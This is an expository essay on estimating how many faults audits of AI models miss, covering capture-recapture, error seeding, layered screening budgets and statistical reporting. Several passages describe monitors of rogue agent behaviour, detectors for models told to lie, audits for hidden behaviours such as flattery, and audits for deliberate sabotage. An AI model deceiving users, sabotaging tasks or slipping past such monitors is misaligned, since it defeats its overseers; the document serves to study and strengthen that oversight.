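Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on inspections, in which several people read a document or piece of code and list its defects. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections of code and design documents found only 57% of defects on average.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from experiments in which NASA software professionals read requirements documents. Researchers had put known defects back into the documents, so the true totals, from 15 to 29, were known. Six to eight people had read each document independently. Briand and colleagues combined their results into every possible team of two to six and calculated the estimate each team's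 results would have given.

With two inspectors, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate was typically 45% too low, and two other common formulas were 36% and 52% too low. If the 45% applied to the audit with 18 and 15 findings, the estimate of 27 would mean a true total of about 49. Briand and colleagues concluded that all of the formulas need at least four inspectors. For four or more, they recommend the *jackknife*, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. They also tried multiplying low estimates by a constant based on past inspections, but this made the results more variable. The corrected estimate was often still too low when inspectors had missed an unusually large share of the defects.

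El-Emam and Laitenberger are more positive about using two inspectors because they judge the method by the decision it leads to. An organisation usually wants to know whether to inspect a document again, and it can decide correctly even if its estimate of the total number of defects is off. In their simulations, decisions based on Chapman's formula were better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. But simulation results depend on assumptions about how hard the defects are to find. I would keep looking if a two-auditor estimate suggested that many faults remained, but I would not rely on a low estimate to stop.

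AI agents make it cheap to have four or more auditors. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports 24 audits in which AI agents looked for memory-safety bugs in software written in the programming language Rust. The agents found 51 different defects that weren't already public. Exactly one audit found each of 15 of them, while at least half of the audits found each of another 14. Some defects are clearly much easier for these agents to find than others, which is the situation the jackknife is meant for. Its simplest version treats defects found only once as a sign of how many were found by nobody:

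estimated total = defects found + defects found only once × (audits − 1) ÷ audits

This gives 51 + 15 × 23 ÷ 24, or about 65 defects, 14 of which the audits did not find. The estimate is rough because the audits used two different models and varying amounts of guidance, and it leaves out any defect that AI agents can't recognise at all.

Other uses of capture-recapture with AI tools have been cautious. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) searched 2,000 betting markets for a given subject, by keyword and by meaning. The searches flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common, which gives an estimated total of 91 relevant markets (interval 78 to 104). The two searches tend to miss the same markets, so the paper uses the estimate to diagnose how they fail, not as a count. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies the method to reviews of AI-assisted work, but only to interpret results afterward,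 with no known total to check against.

### Planting faults in a live audit

*Error seeding* means adding known faults to the systems under audit and counting how many the auditors find. Harlan Mills proposed it for software testing in 1972. Seeding measures auditors during their real work, with their usual time limits and workload, whereas a reference set measures them in a separate trial.

Suppose the company adds 25 versions with planted faults to the 1,000 without disclosing this to the people or tools doing the audit. The layered audit finds 18 of them, or 72%, and confirms 36 real faults. If planted and real faults are equally hard to find, the estimated total of real faults is 36 / 0.72 = 50. With only 25 planted faults, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 51% to 88%, so the total could be from 41 to 71.

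Seeding can reveal problems that sampling the cleared versions can't. The company knows where the planted faults are, so it will notice if both the screen and the deep test miss one. It can also see which test failed and whether flagged versions get less careful attention on a busy day.

As with reference sets, the planted faults may not resemble real ones. Briand and colleagues cite Musa and colleagues, who argued in the 1980s that seeding gives inaccurate estimates because planted defects are much easier to find. If the audit found 90% of the planted faults but only 72% of the real ones, the company would estimate a total of 40 real faults instead of 50 and think it had missed 4 when it had missed 14. Capture-recapture with two auditors avoids this problem because it uses only real faults. Basin suggested it in 1973 as an alternative to Mills's method, treating the faults found by the first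 tester as the marked ones.

Researchers have tested AI auditors by injecting faults, usually into collections of test records rather than a live audit. *CascadeLedger* (2026) does this for systems that pass a question from one language model to another. Quick checks of the logs found 67% of the injected faults. Adding a few deeper checks per record, which rerun the system from sampled points with altered inputs, raised this to 98% and increased the time per record from about 2 to 4 milliseconds. These rates are for the kinds of fault the researchers thought to inject.

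Even a planted fault doesn't guarantee a correct answer key. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered valid records of AI agents' work to break a stated rule, then asked AI auditors to find the violation. The first version's answer key was wrong. For the next version, the researchers wrote two separate programs to check every record against the rules, and kept a record only if the violations found matched the answer key exactly. A company that seeds its audit needs a similar check, because a planted fault can cause a second, unintended one.

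## Dividing a budget between screening and deeper tests

An auditor can usually find a few of the faults the screen missed by spending more, so it helps to know what each extra fault costs to find. Suppose that in the 1,000-model example one run of the screen costs 1 unit and one deep test costs 100. Screening all the models costs 1,000 and deep tests on the 135 flagged ones cost 13,500, so the layered audit costs 14,500 and finds 36 faults. The same money would pay for deep tests of 145 models picked at random, which would find six or seven faults.

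| Design | Deep tests | Total cost | Faults found | Cost of each extra fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen, then deep test | 135 | 14,500 | 36 | 400 |
| Looser screen (95% detection, 30% false flags), then deep test | 333 | 34,250 | 43 | 2,900 |
| Deep test on everything | 1,000 | 100,000 | 45 | 29,000 |

The last column compares each design with the one above it, and the original audit with no audit at all. The calculation for the looser screen uses the 42.75 faults it finds on average. The average cost per fault is a poor guide to this choice. With deep tests on everything, the average is about 2,200, but the last two or so faults cost 65,750 in total.

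Finding each additional faulty version takes more of the budget because each step adds versions that are less likely to be faulty. About 30% of the versions that the original screen flags are faulty. The looser screen flags another 198, of which about 4% are faulty. Of the 667 that both screens clear, 0.4% are faulty.

### When to loosen the threshold

Let *c* be the cost of a deep test, *d* its detection rate, *H* the harm of a missed fault in the same units, and *p* the chance that a version is faulty, given its score on the screen. A deep test prevents an expected harm of *pdH*, so it is worth running if

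*p* > *c* ÷ (*dH*)

If a missed fault does 1,000 units of harm, the company should run the deep test on versions with more than an 11% chance of being faulty, which means keeping the original screen. At 10,000 units the cut-off is 1.1%, and the looser screen is better. The cost of the audit plus the harm from missed faults is then 106,750, compared with 154,500 for the original screen and 150,000 for deep tests on everything. At 50,000 units the cut-off is 0.2%, and the company should skip the screen and run the deep test on every version.

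The three designs are only three points on a scale. Of the 198 extra versions, those that scored just below the original threshold are probably more likely to be faulty than those near the looser one. The best threshold is the score at which the chance of a fault equals the cut-off, and it will often lie between these two thresholds.

The looser screen also makes about four more false accusations. If wrongly blocking a customer costs 1,000 units, these raise the cost of each extra fault found from about 2,900 to 3,500 units.

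Few companies can estimate the harm of a missed fault, but they can work out what figure their choice of screen implies. Keeping the original screen makes sense only if a missed fault costs the company less than about 2,900 units, the price of 29 deep tests. If its managers would pay more than that to avoid a missed fault, the threshold is too strict.

### How prevalence changes the answer

The next table gives the cost of each extra fault at three levels of prevalence.

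| Prevalence | Total cost, original audit | Per fault, original audit | Per extra fault, looser screen | Per extra fault, deep test on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11,700 | 1,600 | 14,800 | 152,000 |
| 5% | 14,500 | 400 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 20% | 25,000 | 170 | 700 | 6,200 |

A company that values the harm of a missed fault at 10,000 units should use the original screen at 1% prevalence, the looser screen at 5%, and deep tests on every model at 20%. Because the best choice depends on prevalence, the company shouldn't copy a threshold from a trial in which half the models were faulty. At that prevalence, each extra fault the looser screen finds costs about 260 units, one-eleventh of the cost at 5%.

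The total cost of a layered audit changes much less with prevalence than the cost per fault does, because most flags are false when faults are rare. In *StepShield* (2026), for example, a free rule-based program checks the actions of AI agents one step at a time. It decides 74.2% of the steps itself and passes the rest to a language model that costs $0.0003 a step, which saves 74.2% of the cost of having the language model check everything. When the share of rogue behaviour rises from 1% to 20%, the share of steps passed on rises only from 25.1% to 26.9%. The savings are therefore robust, as the paper concludes, but there are about 19 times as many paid checks per rogue case at 1% as at 20%, so a monitor that is good value at the higher rate may be poor value at the lower one.

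### When the number of deep tests is fixed

The limit is often the number of experts or the time before a release, not money. Suppose the company can run only about 60 deep tests. If it keeps the original screen and tests 60 of the 135 flagged versions at random, it finds 16 faults. If it loosens the screen and tests 60 of the 333 flagged versions at random, it finds only about 8.

The company should raise the threshold instead. Suppose a stricter setting detects 60% of faulty versions and falsely flags 3% of sound ones. It flags 30 faulty versions and about 29 sound ones, and the deep tests confirm 27 faults. With a fixed number of deep tests, the best policy is to test the versions most likely to be faulty first.

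A fixed number of deep tests works poorly when prevalence rises. With about 140 deep tests, the company can use the original screen at 5% prevalence and find 72% of the faults. At 20% prevalence, that screen would flag 240 versions, so the company would have to use the stricter setting and would find only 54%. Yet extra deep tests are the best value at the higher prevalence, where returning to the original setting would cost about 270 units per extra fault found.

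Ranking versions by their chance of a fault assumes that the deep test works equally well on all of them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) ranks inputs by uncertainty instead. It screens each batch with a probe that reads the monitored model's internal values, then sends a fixed number of the inputs the probe is least sure about to a larger language model, which takes more compute.

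Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, object that the probe's uncertainty doesn't show whether the larger model would do better. In one of their examples, the probe correctly rated a question about a wrist scan as low-stakes, but the older method would still have passed it to the larger model, which would have got it wrong. In another, the probe was confidently wrong about a request for ways to damage someone's car, so the older method would not have passed it to the larger model, which had the right answer.

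Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict how much the larger model would improve on the first probe's answer, and pass on only the inputs where the predicted improvement exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold using a statistical test on labelled examples, so that the share of inputs passed on stays within the budget with 90% confidence. The procedure can also minimize calls to the larger model while meeting a fixed accuracy target, although sometimes no threshold meets the target.

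Performance is measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a budget of 35% of inputs, the newer method's AUROC was 0.04 higher than the older one's. The newer method also stopped calling the larger model when more calls no longer helped, whereas a fixed quota uses up every call, even when the larger model's answers are worse than the probe's. The budget guarantee covers only inputs that resemble the labelled examples. Half of those examples were high-stakes, a far larger share than most companies would see.

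### A second screen or a third layer

The company could also add a second screen with the same error rates and run the deep test on any version that either screen flags. If the two screens err independently, they detect 96% of faulty versions and falsely flag 19% of sound ones. The audit then costs 24,850 units and finds 43 faults, slightly more than the audit with the looser screen, for about 9,400 units less. Each extra fault found costs about 1,400 units, half as much as with the looser screen.

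This advantage remains when the screens overlap somewhat. If the two screens' misses have a correlation of 0.5, and so do their false flags, the audit costs about 20,200 units and finds about 40 faults, at 1,600 units for each extra one. If the second screen only repeats the first one's verdicts, the company pays another 1,000 units and finds no more faults.

A third layer between the screen and the deep test can cut the number of deep tests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such chains, in which each classifier uses more compute than the last, to a 2001 paper by Viola and Jones on detecting objects in images. Their first stage used little compute and rejected most of the candidates. The 2026 paper also cites work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who found that a probe followed by a language model performs almost as well as the language model alone and uses little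 more compute than the probe.

Suppose the company can buy a middle test that costs 10 units. It detects 95% of the faulty versions that reach it and flags 20% of the sound ones, independently of the other tests.

| Design | Total cost | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Original screen, deep test | 14,500 | 36.0 |
| Original screen, middle test, deep test | 8,050 | 34.2 |
| Looser screen, deep test | 34,250 | 42.8 |
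| Looser screen, middle test, deep test | 14,540 | 40.6 |

The looser screen with a middle test finds four or five more faults than the original audit at almost the same cost. The middle test makes the looser screen affordable by clearing most of its false flags, so the company should make both changes together.

A middle test saves money if it costs less than the deep tests it avoids. If it clears a share *q* of the versions that reach it, and a deep test costs *c*, it must cost less than *qc*. In the audit with the looser screen it clears 69% of them, so it would save money at any price below 69 units. But it also wrongly clears some faulty versions. In that audit it saves about 19,700 units and misses about two more faults, which is about 9,200 units saved per missed fault. A company that puts the harm of a missed fault above 9,200 units should therefore leave it out.

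The calculation also depends on how many of the screen's false flags the middle test clears. If both tests tend to flag the same sound versions, so that the middle test clears only 20% of the false flags instead of 80%, the saving falls to about 1,200 units per lost fault. As with the deep test, the relevant rates are those on versions the screen has flagged.

### Trading model access for data and computing power

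An auditor's budget also includes things that money alone may not buy, such as permission to see a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one kind of resource can replace another. They trained a small neural network to do an audit task, and repeated this with different combinations of access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries or transcripts) and computing power (the size of that network). Combinations that reach the same score show how much of one resource makes up for having less of another.

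Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers to test how well an auditor could estimate fairness gaps, meaning how much a classifier's average prediction differs between two groups of people. More data reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's network was reasonably large, and a larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access to the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers explain that the gap is a difference between averages of the classifier's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs already has the information needed to estimate it.

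Access mattered most when the task was to detect a dishonest developer, who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. With only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction, the detector's AUROC was about 0.5, regardless of data and computing power. Adding the classifier's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and some of its internal layers added another 0.05 or 0.06 each. More data stopped helping after about 100 queries per model.

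Lie detection used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training data, a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about a simple factual statement. The table gives the average AUROC for the largest detector.

| What the detector could read | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
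| The same, plus one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five more layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

An audit using 100 transcripts and one internal layer did slightly better (0.92) than one using 3,000 transcripts without that layer (0.90). If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to detection rates of about 76% and 70% at a 10% false-flag rate. The five further layers added very little, so an auditor negotiating with a company could give them up. Using a detector with 25 times as many parameters added at most 0.035.

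The 3,000 transcripts cover only about 300 to 330 different statements per model, so 3,000 transcripts that each covered a different statement might have scored higher than 0.90. The trade-off between more transcripts and access to internal layers also varied between models. On Mistral, the smallest model, 3,000 transcripts without internal layers scored 0.88, and 100 transcripts with one layer scored 0.85.

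Once an auditor has permission, reading a model's internal layers takes little compute. Goyal and colleagues needed 0.2 to 1.2 hours of GPU time per model to extract them for about 5,000 transcripts, so a detector of this kind could serve as a screen.

But the detectors did much worse on kinds of lie missing from their training data. Goyal and colleagues tried them on models that denied knowing the answers to dangerous questions, chose wrong answers to such questions, or misdescribed their own character. With all the data and access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Under the same bell-curve assumption, detection at a 10% false-flag rate falls from about 98% to 25%. A company using such a detector to screen its 1,000 versions would flag about 13 of the 50 faulty ones instead of 49. On the wrong answers, the AUROC for two of the models was 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

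With full access, the detectors' average score on new kinds of lie fell from 0.70 after training on 100 transcripts of the original kind to 0.67 after training on 3,000. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned details specific to the training lies, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. If they learned those traces, part of the 0.99 score reflects how well a detector recognises that instruction. Money for more data might be better spent on new kinds of lie than on more examples of the same kind, although the study did not test this.

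These are laboratory results for three tasks, and a better detector might need less of any resource. Still, auditors can use them when negotiating with a developer. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and they couldn't query the main model involved. If a developer refuses a request, an auditor who knows how much of one resource makes up for a lack of another on that task can ask for more of whatever would compensate, or say that nothing would.

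### Spreading tests across levels of danger

A budget also has to cover faults of different severity. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this for tests of what an AI system can do, such as helping with a cyberattack. They order the tests by the severity of the danger they can reveal, and take the most severe danger found as the estimate of how dangerous the system is. If the tests have a constant sensitivity *r* per level of danger, and the system is *k* levels past a threshold that matters, then

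P(the tests show that it passed the threshold) = 1 − exp(−*rk*)

At *r* = 1, the tests have a 63% chance of detecting a system one level past the threshold and an 86% chance of detecting one two levels past. If nobody has built tests above the threshold, *r* is zero there and so is the chance of detection, however thoroughly the auditors test for lesser dangers.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current best estimate of what systems can do and tests for much more severe dangers. The nearby tests keep the estimate up to date, and the severe ones limit how long a dangerous system can go unnoticed. Their model assumes that danger runs along a single scale and that tests never raise a false alarm, and nobody has measured *r* for real tests. It therefore supports dividing the budget but can't show what the proportions should be.

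### Letting each result choose the next test

In *adaptive auditing*, the auditor uses each result to decide what to test next and when to stop. Investigator agents already work this way, as do engineers who follow up a new system's odd answers with 10 to 50 carefully chosen cases. This saves money by concentrating tests on the system's weak spots, but it invalidates the usual statistics. An auditor who recalculates an ordinary significance test after every result, and stops as soon as it indicates a fault, will eventually report one even in a sound system.

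Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets. They define a failure as any sufficiently common group of inputs, such as 5% or more of the total, on which the system's success rate is below a target. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the group under test is such a failure. After each answer, the auditor multiplies the money by

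(probability of the result if the group is a failure) ÷ (probability of the result at the target rate)

Suppose the target is 85% and the auditor bets on 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.40 ÷ 0.15, or 2.67, and a right answer by 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or 0.71. If the system meets the target, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to profit. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 times its starting amount is then at most 1 in 20, so an auditor who reports a failure at that point has a false-flag rate of at most 5%, no matter how they chose the questions or when they looked at the results. Five wrong answers in ten tests would be enough, since 2.67⁵ × 0.71⁵ is about 24.

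A second bet covers the opposite conclusion, that the system has passed. It starts only after a number of tests the auditor sets in advance, because Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do better than chance at declaring a pass before then. The auditor can still report a fault during those tests.

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answers graduate-level science questions and gave it a weakness in chemistry. They allowed up to 250 tests and compared an adaptive auditor, which retrained a model of the system's weak spots after every answer, with two fixed plans. One sampled evenly across subjects and levels of difficulty. The other used 30 extra answers to learn where the weak spots were, then stopped updating. The adaptive auditor detected the weakness substantially more often than either plan, especially when it also adjusted the size of its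 bets. An auditor who already knew the weak spot needed only 15 to 25 tests, so prior knowledge can help more than a better method.

The fixed plans also often passed a system that had the weakness. Such a pass was statistically correct, since it meant only that the auditor's strategy had not found a failure, but a reader could easily take it as proof that the system was sound. Zhou and colleagues warn against making general safety claims based on weak auditors' results. When the system was sound, the stronger auditors needed many more tests to pass it. The researchers regard this as a good sign because those auditors had searched harder.

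They also audited a real language-model tool that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The tool agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but this ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor was not told which categories were weak, but it learned to concentrate on them and needed fewer tests than the fixed plans to find the failures. The method works well for faults like these, which affect a whole category. It would miss a model that sabotages one task in 1,000 unless the auditor could find a group of tasks in which sabotage was common.

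Valid early stopping saves few tests by itself. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) studies services that secretly replace the AI model a customer is paying for. A betting test detected over 99% of the easier substitutions after an average of 28 or 68 queries, depending on the replacement. This is comparable to a fixed plan with the ideal number of queries, but the auditor doesn't need to know that number beforehand. For a replacement very similar to the original, the test was still inconclusive at its limit of 200 queries.

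Early stopping would also save little in the 1,000-model example. Suppose the deep test can confirm a fault after a quarter of its usual length but must run in full to clear a version. The company would save 75 units on each of the 36 confirmed faults, or 2,700 of the 13,500 units it spends on deep tests. Most of the rest goes to sound versions that the screen flagged by mistake, so a better screen would save more.

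## Reporting a detection rate

A detection rate describes one procedure, run on one set of systems to find one kind of fault. Anyone who publishes the rate should also give readers enough information to judge whether it applies to their own case. For a layered audit, that means stating:

- the class of fault and its size, such as how often the behaviour appears
- the unit that the percentage counts (versions, runs or transcripts)
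- the operating point of each test
- what the auditors knew in advance and what they could access
- how the organisers made the reference set, including its sound systems
- the detection rate and false-flag rate of each layer and of the whole audit
- the detection floor
- what the audit left out, and why

Auditors can leave things out without noticing, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to show whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the auditor excluded. They describe a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its reading limit. A digital signature on such a record would be valid even though the record covered only part of the page.

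Tests of AI models can be cut short in the same way. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) first limited models to 320 tokens per answer on a set of maths problems, which cut off about 30% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. When they raised the limit to 768 tokens and accepted a second answer format, the model's score rose from 71% to 93%. An auditor who cuts off transcripts could likewise miss sabotage that happens late in a task.

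### Intervals for small trials

In the trial of Anthropic's pre-release audit, the auditors found all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two sound models. A report of this result should give intervals for both the 100% detection rate and the 0% false-positive rate.

An exact 95% interval contains every true rate that is reasonably consistent with the result. The lower end is the rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which a result at least as low has a 2.5% chance. For three detections in three, the lower end is the detection rate *p* that solves *p*³ = 0.025, or 29%. For no false flags in two, the upper end is the false-flag rate *f* that solves (1 − *f*)² = 0.025, or 84%.

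| Result | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 faulty models flagged | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 0 of 2 sound models flagged | 0% | 0% to 84% |
| 29 of 29 faulty models flagged | 100% | 88% to 100% |
| 48 of 60 faulty models flagged | 80% | 68% to 89% |

The 37% quoted earlier for three out of three is a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% error probability on the low side. A one-sided bound or a two-sided interval is acceptable if the auditor says which it is. The textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), isn't acceptable for results like these, because it gives an interval of zero width at 100% or 0%.

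A predictive value combines the uncertainty in both rates. If 5% of models were faulty, a detection rate of 29% and a false-flag rate of 84% would make fewer than 2% of flags correct. At the other extreme, a false-flag rate of zero would make every flag correct. A company can therefore learn almost nothing from five models about how far to trust a flag.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude from their trial that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. The best support for this is how plain the evidence was in each case, because a count of three is weak support by itself. They were right to limit the conclusion to overt sabotage, the only kind they tested.

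### Repeated runs and shared behaviours

An interval can also be much too narrow if the auditor treats repeated runs on the same model as independent. In *AuditBench*, the agent with ordinary chat tools succeeded in 35.5% of its 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 models. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be 1.96√(0.355 × 0.645 ÷ 896), or about 3 percentage points.

But the 56 models share 14 behaviours, and success depended heavily on the behaviour, ranging from 60 of 64 runs for concern about animal welfare to 17 of 64 for deference to mistaken users. The 896 runs are therefore far from independent.

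A simple remedy is to calculate one success rate per behaviour and treat the 14 rates as the data. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent also reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user. If it found each of these as often as the animal-welfare behaviour, the other ten must average about 12%, and the standard deviation of the 14 rates is about 0.38. The standard error is then 0.38 ÷ √14, or 0.10, and with so few data points the margin of error is about 22 percentage points.

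| What counts as independent | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 896 runs | 32% to 39% |
| 14 behaviours | 13% to 58% |

On this estimate, the 896 runs provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. Ten times as many runs would barely narrow the wider interval, but four times as many behaviours, with a similar spread, would roughly halve it.

Repeating an experiment with new random seeds does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test questions. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on leaked test questions and measured how much of the gain carried over to reworded versions. After one training run per model, the estimate was 77%. Three more runs per model changed it to 76% but did not narrow the interval of 50% to 113%, because every run used the same questions.

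The shared behaviours matter less when an auditor compares two tools. Both tools are tested on the same 14 behaviours, so the auditor can compare their results on each one. For example, the two strongest tools that used a model's internals each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14. If a tool made no difference and there were no ties, it would still beat chat on at least 8 about 40% of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence that either tool helps.

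The main experiment used one underlying model and one investigator, and one person read the transcripts in Anthropic's trial, so the data cannot show how results would vary if any of these were different. Auditors should report the number of runs, models, behaviours, underlying models and investigators, and calculate the interval from the level to which they want to generalise.

### Testing the whole decision rule

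A decision rule is everything used to turn the raw results into a verdict, including thresholds, follow-up tests and any requirement that two results agree. An auditor who knows the detection rate of each part can still badly misjudge the detection rate of the whole audit.

Opoku and Banahene measured this for an audit of a different fault. A model may have seen a test's questions during training, which would inflate its score. They ask each model 200 published questions, plus two reworded versions of each with the same answer, and calculate how much better the model does on the published wording. Because rewording can itself make a question harder, they also measure this gap on control questions that have never been published.

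The audit accuses a model only if two intervals both exclude zero. The first is the interval for the gap itself. The second allows for the control questions and for a further 2 points of difference between the two sets. If the gap lies between *L* and *U*, and the control gap between *L*꜀ and *U*꜀, the second interval runs from

*L* − *U*꜀ − 0.02 to *U* − *L*꜀ + 0.02

Suppose the gap is 10 points, give or take 5, and the control gap is 0, give or take 9. The first interval runs from 5 to 15 points and excludes zero. The second runs from −6 to 26 and includes zero, so the auditor makes no accusation.

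To find out how often this happens, they repeatedly resampled their real results, planted an advantage of known size and applied the whole rule. They ran 4,000 simulated audits for each setting, using grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and school science questions (ARC).

| Planted advantage | Maths, first interval only | Maths, both intervals | Science, first interval only | Science, both intervals |
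|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 53% | 0% | 84% | 2% |
| 10 points | 96% | 5% | 100% | 11% |
| 15 points | 100% | 23% | 100% | 34% |
| 20 points | 100% | 58% | 100% | 64% |

When no advantage was planted, the full rule made a false accusation in at most 0.4% of audits. Such a strict rule may suit an auditor who is about to accuse a company of cheating, but a clean result is then almost no evidence against an advantage. If the rule has a 5% chance of detecting a ten-point advantage, a clean result lowers the odds of one by only about 5%. The full rule cleared all five audited models on both sets of questions.

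The detection rates are low largely because the control set is small, with 60 maths questions and 40 science questions. The rule would detect a ten-point advantage in maths 13% of the time with 200 control questions, and 58% of the time if there were also 800 published questions. Opoku and Banahene have registered a larger audit but have not yet run it.

The rule for choosing an interval also affects what an audit can detect. When an audit has fewer than 200 questions, the rule switches to a more conservative interval that holds whatever the data look like. At 100 questions, that interval's margin is 27 points, so the audit can't detect a ten-point advantage.

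Their simulations plant an advantage on the published wording, which is easier to detect than the leak that might cause it. When they trained the four models on leaked questions, accuracy on those questions rose by an average of 25 points relative to questions that hadn't leaked, and accuracy on the reworded versions rose by 19 points. The audit compares the two wordings, so it could detect only the 6-point difference. They ran the full rule on one of these models, after leaking half of the audited questions, and it produced no accusation. An auditor should therefore name the fault that was planted, because a detection rate for "a ten-point advantage on the published wording" is not a detection rate for leaked questions.

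To test a layered audit in full, organisers should fix the rule in advance, put every system in the reference set through it exactly as in a live audit, and count only the final verdicts. They should also run the deep test on systems the screen cleared. Those results don't count towards the audit's detection rate, but they show whether the two tests miss the same faults.

### What existing formats ask

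The most developed template for reporting an AI audit is probably the *audit card*, which Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with experts. It asks auditors to explain their justifications, assumptions and limitations, and to report on six subjects:

- who the auditors are
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
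- how the client chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work

The card's checklist covers much of what a reader needs to interpret a detection rate, including which version the auditors tested, what they excluded, whether they had black-box or white-box access, how long they had, and what would make the findings obsolete. But it has no question about how often the auditors find the faults they look for, or how often they flag a sound system. The closest questions concern expertise, experience, accreditation and training, and an auditor could answer every question on the checklist fully without ever having taken part in a blind trial.

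Published reports left out much of this context too. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how thoroughly they covered the card's subjects, and the average was 0.86 out of 2. Only 7 of the 20 included anything about the auditors' access or resources, and none included what would make its findings obsolete. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, only 2 required or recommended disclosing access and resources. The scoring was coarse, and practice may have improved since. The study's interviewees said people mostly judge evaluators informally, by reputation and past work.

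Cen and Alur point out that some industries have government bodies that oversee their auditors, such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States. A blind trial run by an outside body could provide a similar check on AI auditors and would measure their accuracy.

The protocol by Ghanem and Al-Bander calls for reporting the auditor's own accuracy. If someone has measured the auditor's performance, auditors must report the detection floor and the false-flag rate together or not at all. It would be better to make auditors write "not measured" when no one has, so that readers don't have to notice a missing line.

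An audit card could fill the gap with three more questions. How many faulty systems and how many sound ones were used in blind tests of this procedure? How many of each did it flag? How do those systems differ from the ones in this audit?

### A specimen report

This report covers the company with 1,000 fine-tuned versions. Before the live audit, the company ran a blind trial on 60 faulty and 180 sound versions. The trial is a made-up example. All intervals are exact 95% confidence intervals.

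| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | Fine-tuning that makes the model give harmful answers to about 1% of test questions |
| Unit | One fine-tuned version |
| Screen | 160 questions per version, with a threshold fixed before the trial |
| Deep test | Investigation by an expert, with a written standard for what counts as a fault |
| Access | Questions and answers for the screen; the customer's training data and the model's weights for the deep test |
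| What the experts knew | The class of fault, but not which versions were faulty, how many were, or what the screen had found |
| Reference set | 60 faulty versions, each fine-tuned on a different harmful dataset; 180 sound versions, fine-tuned on harmless data |
| Screen's results in the trial | Flagged 48 of 60 faulty versions (80%; 68% to 89%) and 18 of 180 sound ones (10%; 6% to 15%) |
| Deep test's results, run on all 240 | Flagged 54 of 60 faulty versions (90%; 79% to 96%) and 4 of 180 sound ones (2%; 0.6% to 5.6%) |
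| Whole audit's results in the trial | Flagged 43 of 60 faulty versions (72%; 59% to 83%) and 0 of 180 sound ones (0%; 0% to 2%) |
| Detection floor | Faults in 1% of answers, found with at least 60% probability at 95% confidence; no 90/95 figure demonstrated |
| Live audit | Screen flagged 135 of 1,000 versions; deep test flagged 38 of those; further investigation confirmed 36 and cleared 2 |
| Check of cleared versions | 200 of 865, chosen at random; 2 more faults found, so the screen's detection rate in live use is between 56% and 95% |
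| Left out | Hidden goals, faults that appear only after a trigger, languages other than English, and changes made after the audit |

The company measured the whole audit's 72% detection rate directly, so the figure doesn't depend on the two tests making independent errors. Each of the 60 faulty versions came from a different dataset, so they count as 60 independent samples. If they had come from 12 datasets with five versions each, and results within a dataset had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 20, and the margin of error would grow from about 12 points to 20.

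The false-flag rate of 0% should be reported with its interval, because at the upper end, 2%, the audit would wrongly flag 19 of the 950 sound versions. The report should also state the floor, the fault frequency below which the detection rate no longer applies. If a fault appeared in only 0.1% of answers, 160 questions would reveal it about 15% of the time, and the whole audit would detect it even less often.

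Suppose the company's marketing team summarised all this as follows:

> Our two-stage audit is 95% accurate and caught every known faulty model.

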